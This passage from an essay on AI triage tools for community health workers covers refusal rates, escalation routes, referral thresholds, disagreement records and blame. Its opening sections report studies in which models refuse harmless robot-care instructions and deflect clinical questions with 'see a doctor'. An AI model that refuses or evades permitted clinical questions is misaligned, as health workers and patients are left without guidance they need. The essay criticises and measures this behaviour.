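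A high refusal rate isn't a good sign either. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) tested 72 models on instructions for a robot that assists patients. On average, they refused 11.9% of the harmless instructions, and the models that refused more of these were no better at refusing harmful ones. Controlling a robot is a different task from giving advice, but the result is a good reason to measure both how often a tool refuses harmless requests and how often it complies with harmful ones. A triage programme could test its tool on cases it should answer and cases it should pass on, in every language its workers use. *HealMed* counted only explicit refusals, so it would have missed a long answer that never mentions that the child needs urgent care.

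### Why "see a doctor" is not enough

A chatbot can also avoid a question by telling the user to see a doctor. *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026) found that, in mental health support, people's reactions to this advice depended on their circumstances and access to care. One user felt "infantilized" because he already knew he could see a doctor. *Towards culturally-appropriate conversational AI for health in the majority world* (2025), a study with citizens and professionals in Latin America, found that money was the most prominent barrier to care, followed by distance and then clinics without doctors or medicine.

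"See a doctor" is also poor advice to give a community health worker, because families often consult her when they couldn't see one. It omits how soon the child must go and what to do on the way.

Ren found that the Zanzibar assistant originally avoided 32.7% of 312 written cases from Kenya in this way. Ren then rewrote its instructions to have it address the user as a clinician and give the first steps of treatment before advising referral. The share fell to 3.2%, and the answers included 28% of the key facts in physicians' reference answers, up from 14%.

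Potentially harmful answers rose from 12.8% to 15.7%, though the increase could be due to chance. It amounts to nine more potentially harmful answers, alongside 92 fewer evasions. If the increase is real, the trade is worthwhile if a potentially harmful answer does less than about ten times as much damage as an evasion. That is plausible where the nearest doctor is hours away, but much less plausible where one is in the next room. An LLM graded all the answers, and no nurse-midwife has used the assistant with patients. The assistant also works only in English, although the nurses speak Swahili, because nobody had evaluated the Swahili instructions.

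The choice of model mattered more than the instructions. Another small model gave fuller answers but also more dangerous ones, including a syphilis dose about ten times too low. A much larger model, which needs a server, answered every case under the most detailed instructions, and only 4.2% of its answers were potentially harmful. Where the connection is reliable, a better model may largely remove the conflict between helpfulness and safety.

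When a tool abstains because it is unsure, though, it makes little sense to let the same model improvise treatment advice. Clinicians can write the interim advice beforehand, based on the local protocol and on what the worker may legally do. For the feverish two-year-old, it might look like this:

> The app cannot tell whether this child needs referral. Plan to refer unless a nurse or doctor advises otherwise.  
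> Call the nurse now. If nobody answers within 10 minutes, leave for the health centre.  
> If the child is limp, cannot drink, has a seizure or struggles to breathe, leave at once and call on the way.  
> If the child is awake and can swallow, keep giving fluids or breast milk. Give nothing by mouth during a seizure or if the child is unconscious.  
> Give only the medicines that your protocol allows before referral.

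This message is an untested draft. The ten-minute limit is meant to keep an unanswered call from delaying the journey. If the app abstained on every third child in a village, referring those children by default would fill the health centre with healthy children, so the programme has to track how often the app abstains.

Some families will not be able to travel that night. Wadhwa and colleagues call for "feasibility-aware advice" when the official protocol conflicts with local constraints. The app could have a button labelled "The family cannot go". It would alert the nurse and explain how to watch the child overnight, which changes in the child's condition mean the family must find transport whatever the cost, and when the worker should return. Showing this plan from the start might encourage families to stay at home, so the worker should see it only after she has tried to arrange the trip.

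## Where should a disagreement go, and who answers for the outcome?

In an urgent case, a disagreement should go to whichever person or test can settle it fastest, and if there is none, the patient should go to the health centre. The people who built the tool, chose its settings and staffed the phone line should answer for most of the outcome. In practice, the rules on responsibility are unsettled, and the worker is the easiest person to blame.

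### Six routes

| Route | Usual delay | Main cost | What it can settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the measurement | A minute or two | The worker's time | Whether she miscounted or mistyped |
| Do a cheap test on the spot | Minutes | A device or test kit | Whether there is a sign she can't see, such as low oxygen |
| Call a supervisor | Minutes if she answers, days if she doesn't | Airtime and goodwill | What the protocol requires |
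| Ask a remote clinician | Minutes by phone, hours by message | Staff for the line | A hard judgement about one patient |
| Refer anyway | The journey | The family's time and money | Whether the child is severely ill |
| Review later | Days to months | Reviewers' time | Whether the tool needs fixing for the next child |

Repeating a measurement takes little effort, but it only catches measurement errors. For example, recounting breaths won't help if the app never asks about drinking.

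A cheap test can add a new fact. *Predicting referral need for febrile children in low-resource community settings* (Chandna, Koshiaris and colleagues, 2026) covers 3,405 children under five with fever at seven hospitals in five Asian countries. The researchers built models to predict which children would die or need organ support within two days, then tested them on the 824 Cambodian children. A model that used only simple signs, such as heart rate and repeated vomiting, would have sent home 25% of the severely ill children. Adding a reading from a pulse oximeter, a clip that measures oxygen in the blood, lowered that to 11%. The researchers estimate that using the oximeter would add 69 cents to the average cost per child. But it is hard to get a reading from a small child who is crying and wriggling, and many clinics lack probes that fit small children.

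Supervisors can be hard to reach. In the *ASHABot* study, ASHAs usually met their ANM once a week. ANMs who answered forwarded questions took 31 hours on average, and none replied after 5 p.m. A phone call should be faster, but *Formalising remote consulting in primary care services for underserved populations* found that health workers in Nigeria and Tanzania often paid for calls themselves. Networks also failed in heavy rain, and people didn't always know which number to ring. A free number stored in the app would solve the problems of cost and not knowing whom to ring.

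Uganda had such a line, a free call centre where four nurses and two clinical officers supported about 3,500 CHWs (Kok, Terra and colleagues, 2023, *Using telehealth to support community health workers in Uganda during COVID-19*). It took 35,553 calls in just over 15 months, or about 76 a day, and 82% of the CHWs used it. Some calls were about supplies, not patients. The line closed at 11 p.m. on weekdays and 6 p.m. at weekends, so it could not have helped with a child who got worse at midnight. The study used call records, interviews and surveys, which can't show whether patients did better. Last Mile Health reports that Ethiopia's HEP Assist call centre resolved 90% of consultations, but "resolved" means that the worker got the guidance she asked for, so this figure doesn't show whether patients did better either.

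Written advice is slower. *The Development of a Multilingual Tool for Facilitating the Primary-Specialty Care Interface* reports on 1,039 cases that MSF field staff in 41 countries sent to specialists. The median wait for a first reply was 5.3 hours, and a quarter of the cases waited more than 16 hours. In *User Feedback on the MSF Tele-Expertise Service After a 4-Year Pilot Trial*, staff wanted an answer within about nine hours. A nine-hour wait is acceptable for a puzzling rash but too long for a limp child. Some users also can't follow the advice they get. *A web-based telemedicine system for low-resource settings 13 years on* (Patterson and Wootton, 2013) found that 78% of respondents to a survey about a similar service could follow the specialist's advice.

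Referral requires the patient to travel, even when it seems the safe choice. Capital Ethiopia (2026) quotes Fikre, a health worker who lacked the confidence to treat complex cases and sent exhausted patients on to another health centre after they had travelled four hours over difficult terrain to reach her. Transport may not come, either. *Digital Health Interventions in Emergency Obstetric and Newborn Care Services* reports that a Ugandan call centre sent ambulances for 84% of its 2,911 calls about mothers and newborns, while a smaller one in Ghana met 61% of its ambulance requests.

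### The unequal-cost rule

How sure should a worker be before she refers a child? Suppose that missing a severely ill child is 50 times as bad as an unneeded referral. If *p* is the chance that the child is severely ill, keeping the child at home has an expected cost of 50*p*, and referral has an expected cost of 1 − *p*. She should refer when

50*p* > 1 − *p*, which is the same as *p* > 1/51, or about 2%.

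The figure of 50 is a value judgement, so it can't come from a study. But 2% is realistic. Chandna and colleagues used it as their referral cut-off, based on field experience, and proposed monitoring by phone or a second visit for children whose risk was between 0.5% and 2%.

An earlier study, *External validation of clinical severity scores to guide referral* (Chandna, Mwandigha and colleagues, 2023), shows what different cut-offs would mean in practice. It used 3,010 visits by children under two with coughs, colds and chest infections to a refugee clinic on the Thailand-Myanmar border. The child needed oxygen in 104 of these visits. The table gives the results for one of the study's models.

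| Refer if the chance of needing oxygen is at least | A missed child counts as much as | Visits referred | Children needing oxygen who are referred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 unneeded referrals | 24% | 97% |
| 5% | 19 | 14% | 87% |
| 10% | 9 | 9% | 75% |
| 20% | 4 | 5% | 59% |
| 40% | 1.5 | 2% | 28% |

Lowering the cut-off from 5% to 1% would have meant 300 more referrals and found about ten more children who needed oxygen, or about one for every 30 extra trips. That is worthwhile if missing one of these children is as bad as 50 unneeded trips, but not if it is only as bad as 19. The researchers built and tested this model on the same children, so it would probably do somewhat worse elsewhere.

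### Why raising urgency should be easier than lowering it

In the earlier fever example, about 11% of the children the app flags are severely ill, compared with 0.6% of those it clears, so the 2% rule gives the same answer as the app by default. Suppose a worker with no skill at spotting the app's errors overrides it for 100 children chosen at random. An unneeded trip counts as one point of harm, and a missed severely ill child counts as 50.

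| Random override of 100 children | Gain | Loss | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refers children the app cleared | 0.6 sick children found (30 points) | 99 unneeded trips (99 points) | −70 |
| Cancels referrals the app advised | 89 unneeded trips avoided (89 points) | 11 sick children missed (556 points) | −467 |

Both are mistakes, but cancelling referrals at random does nearly seven times as much harm. A programme can therefore let a worker raise a case's urgency on her own authority but require a second opinion before she lowers it.

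She does need a reason to raise it. The odds that a cleared child is severely ill are 1 to 168, and the rule requires odds of 1 to 50, so what she has noticed must be at least 3.4 times as common among severely ill children as among the others. The limpness and refusal to drink in the earlier example are 20 times as common, which is easily enough, but general unease may not be. In Kano, the CHEWs were only 1.06 times as likely to reject an unhelpful recommendation as a helpful one, and a feeling that distinguishes cases so poorly would not justify a three-hour journey. To cancel a referral, she would need a reassuring sign that is more than six times as common among children who aren't severely ill, which is a lot to ask of a worker on her own.

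England's ambulance services already work roughly this way. *Why do ambulance services have different non-transport rates?* explains that staff without clinical training answer emergency calls and use software to set the priority. The services pass a small share of the low-priority calls to a clinician, who may decide that the caller needs only advice. Every other call gets an ambulance, so only a clinician can decide not to send one.

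Some evidence suggests that clinicians are better than other call handlers at lowering urgency. *Clinical advisors at NHS 111 improve accuracy for paediatric patients* examined 972,221 calls about children to England's urgent-care helpline. Clinical advisers handled about a quarter of the calls. They were more accurate than other call handlers, and families followed their advice more reliably. Among adults, *Patient compliance with NHS 111 advice* found that clinical advisers told more callers to look after themselves, perhaps because they were more confident about minor illness. But the advisers may have received different kinds of calls, and a helpline in England has far more support than an ASHA with a phone.

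### Full clinics, poor families and workers who refer everyone

The rule treats every unneeded referral as equally harmful, but a referral does more harm when the clinic is full, because each extra child delays the others, or when the trip costs a family a week's income. If an unneeded referral does three times the usual harm, the cut-off rises from 2% to 5.7% (3/53). Flagged children would still go, but to refer a cleared child, a worker would need a sign at least ten times as common among severely ill children as among other children. The limp child would still qualify, but a child with a milder sign might not.

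Programmes can also reduce the burden of referral on families. A programme can use a lower cut-off if it pays for transport, or if the clinic has a separate queue for children whom a CHW has sent. The 2023 study suggests that a higher cut-off may be acceptable where someone can visit the next day, or call if the family has a phone, because the worker gets another chance to notice that the child is getting worse.

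The rule doesn't support referring everyone in the village. At 50 unneeded trips per missed child, it would justify 200 such trips to find the four children the app misses, but finding them would take 672. In the busier clinic from the same example, 1 in 29 cleared children (3.4%) is severely ill, so the rule supports referring every child, even those the app clears. In such a clinic, the app's "no referral" output is useless as a reason to send a child home, and the programme should turn it off or add a better test.

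Many people can also come to harm in a group whose average risk is low. *Accuracy of telephone triage for predicting adverse outcomes in suspected COVID-19* followed 40,261 callers to the English helpline. Of the callers advised to look after themselves or seek non-urgent care, 1.3% died or needed organ support, which is below the 2% line. But those 310 people made up about a quarter of all the severe outcomes. Anyone who stays at home therefore needs to know which changes in their condition mean they should seek help again.

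If a worker refers nearly every child, a supervisor would learn more by asking which signs she acted on than by counting how many of the children turn out to be severely ill. The numbers are too small to judge her by. Even if she follows the rule perfectly and refers 50 children who each have a 2% chance of severe illness, there is a 36% chance that none of them is severely ill (0.98⁵⁰). If she says she referred them because she was afraid of being blamed, the programme needs to address that fear rather than how she reads the signs.

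### What a record of disagreement should hold

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| The output and what the app knew | "No referral", version 3.2. Age 2, 38.9 °C, cough. App did not ask about drinking. |
| The worker's reason | "Limp, won't drink" |
| What she did | Called the nurse at 18:40, no answer. Left for the health centre at 18:50. |
| What happened to the child | Severe malaria, treated, recovered |
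| The reply to the worker | "You were right to refer. The app will now ask about drinking." |

The app can fill in the output and the times automatically. The worker should be able to give her reason with one tap. The outcome takes the most work to record because someone has to trace each child, including those who stayed at home.

Records like this can help locate an error that an average hides. Suppose workers refer 300 children whom the app cleared, and six turn out to be severely ill. If four of those six were among the 40 children under six months old, the share is 10% for these infants and 0.8% for the rest, so the app probably has a problem with infants. The overall share of 2% hides this because it looks like the result of a tool working as intended, with workers acting right at the cut-off. Splitting the records by village could also reveal a broken thermometer or a clinic with an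 outdated version of the app.

*AI Triage in Primary Care* (Alamoudi, Kontopantelis and colleagues, 2026) suggests reviewing a tool if its sensitivity differs by more than five percentage points between groups. That threshold is reasonable for a large health system, but in a small programme chance alone would often produce a gap that large. A record of disagreements also can't reveal errors that nobody noticed, so, as with the flags that Vietnamese physicians rejected, a programme has to follow up a random sample of the cases with no recorded disagreement.

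Workers need to hear back, partly so that they learn which of their doubts were sound. The ANMs who answered ASHABot's questions complained that it thanked them in the same words whatever they wrote, even "I do not know". They wanted to know whether they had been right. MSF's field staff and specialists named the lack of news about patients as one of their main concerns. Without a reply, a disagreement record is one more form to fill in. Vota writes that digital health programmes usually send workers' data up the system without giving workers support in return.

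Parts of such a system exist. IAED Journal's *green vs yellow* recommends that emergency call-takers document their reason for every override and that a quality unit review it. A special ending on the call's code makes overrides easy to find. In Ethiopia, one app lets health-centre staff accept a referral and send feedback to the health extension worker who made it. But no published evaluation of an AI tool seems to follow a CHW's objection through to the patient's outcome and back to the CHW. Alamoudi and colleagues cite a review of 22 studies of AI triage, none of which used real patient data from primary care. They also found that few studies report any monitoring after launch.

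### Who takes the blame

When a child dies after a triage decision, it is fairer to ask who could have prevented the death than who made the final decision. A worker might follow the app's wrong "no referral" advice, and the child dies at home. Or the app might correctly advise referral, but the worker cancels it and the child dies. She made the final decision in both cases, so judging by that alone would blame her for both deaths.

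| What went wrong | Who could have prevented it |
|---|---|
| The app never asked about drinking | The developer, and the officials who approved the app |
| The cut-off for referral was too high | The managers who chose it |
| Nobody answered the nurse's line | The programme that staffed it |
| The worker typed 26 breaths instead of 62 | The worker, and the designer of a screen that didn't show her the number again |
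| The worker cancelled a referral without examining the child | The worker, and a programme that let her do so alone |

The worker answers for some things on this list, namely examining the child, entering what she finds and following the rules she has learned. She can't answer for errors she had no means of noticing.

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Elish describes how blame for an automated system's failure can fall on a person who had little control over it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. A programme puts health workers in this position when its terms of use make them responsible for every decision but the app won't print a referral slip without a "refer" output. Last Mile Health wants community health workers to override recommendations that go against their judgement, which is good advice only if the organisation protects those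 who follow it.

Judging workers by outcomes makes this worse. At the 2% cut-off, 49 of every 50 referrals are unneeded, so a worker who applies the rule correctly will look wrong almost every time she refers someone. If her supervisor scolds her for wasted trips, she will soon start using a higher cut-off than the programme chose. It is fairer to judge whether her decision was reasonable given what she could see. A referral for a listed danger sign should never count against her.

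It can be hard to say which institution should answer for the outcome. Miller reports, from a survey of 28 NGOs that run CHW programmes in 18 countries, that NGOs or private companies lead 48% of their AI projects with government approval. Another 19% have no government involvement, and governments alone own none. If an NGO's funding ends, there may be nobody left to receive a complaint. In Rwanda, according to PATH, pilots of voice-based LLMs raised the question of who is accountable when the AI's advice conflicts with national referral protocols. PATH lists this as a question for research, which suggests that nobody had a settled answer.

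Regulators have so far concentrated on the product. PATH reports that South Africa's medicines regulator issued its first guidance on AI medical devices in 2025. Manufacturers must show that a device is safe and useful for local patients and keep monitoring it after sale. The EU's AI Act treats health AI as high-risk and requires human oversight. Many poorer countries have few such rules or none. Such rules make a bad tool less likely to reach a CHW, but they don't settle whether she is at fault for following one.

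The World Health Organization's 2021 guidance, *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence for Health*, favours collective responsibility for harm, shared by everyone involved in developing and deploying a tool. It also discusses funds that would compensate patients without anyone having to prove fault. Such a fund would suit community health worker programmes, because a family could get help without accusing a health worker who is also their neighbour. However, the guidance isn't binding.

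Legal rights to contest a decision mostly belong to the patient. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation lets people contest certain decisions about them that rest solely on automated processing, and Kenya's Data Protection Act of 2019 lets them ask for such a decision to be reconsidered. Neither law gives the CHW a right to have her objection heard. If she passes the output on, a programme can argue that a human was involved and the decision was therefore not solely automated. The patient may then lose the right to contest it, and the CHW may be blamed. The EU's Court of Justice limited this argument in 2023, when it ruled that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if the lender relies on it heavily. It is unclear whether courts elsewhere would treat a triage score the same way.

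The operator's protection therefore has to come from her contract or the programme's rules. Either could guarantee that someone will answer each urgent objection within a fixed time, that she won't be punished for raising urgency in good faith, and that she can see her own record if anyone uses it against her. An ASHA whom the state classes as a volunteer may have no employment contract.

### The case for leaving workers fewer decisions

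Some people would object that these measures protect the worker's freedom to disagree rather than the patients. If a tool is much more accurate than the worker, her overrides will do more harm than good, as in the break-even test. Penda's officers, who have far more training than a CHW, rejected about 12 sound alerts for every unsound one.

The Asian fever study supports this view. Chandna and colleagues compared their models with the World Health Organization's danger signs, such as convulsions and lethargy, which are the current basis for referral. Here are their results for 10,000 children, about 30 of whom would become severely ill.

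| Basis for the decision | Referred | Monitored | Severely ill children sent home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger signs alone | 1,700 | 0 | 13 |
| Model with simple signs | 100 | 840 | 8 |
| Model with simple signs and pulse oximeter | 30 | 500 | 3 |

If a programme used the best model but let workers refer any child with a danger sign, it could return to almost 1,700 referrals and find at most three more severely ill children. That is over 500 extra trips for each additional child found, ten times what the unequal-cost rule allows. Danger signs are also somewhat subjective. *Risk stratification of childhood infection using host markers* warns that observers often disagree about whether a child has one.

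This is a good argument against unlimited overrides, and it gets stronger as tools improve. If a better app cleared only children with a 1 in 2,000 chance of severe illness, a sign would have to be 40 times as common among severely ill children as among other children to justify a referral.

But the study doesn't support taking the worker out of the decision. The researchers intend their models for borderline cases, and expect children with obvious signs of severe illness to bypass them. Their definition of severe illness was also narrow, so many more children than the 30 would benefit from hospital care. Only 36 of the children in the test data became severely ill, so the best model might send home anywhere from one to seven of the 30. The model also depends on someone noticing that a child is too weak to sit up or keeps vomiting. In the study, trained research assistants examined the children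 at hospitals. Someone would also have to notice if any of the 500 monitored children got worse, and in most villages that would be the CHW.

A worker with little training should not be able to cancel a referral alone. She should still be able to refer a child because of a serious sign that the tool did not take into account, and to reject an output based on a wrong measurement. For weaker doubts, a phone call is enough. The programme can adjust the list of signs as its records grow. If well under 2% of several hundred children referred for the same reason turn out to be severely ill, that reason should lead to a call to the nurse instead of a referral.
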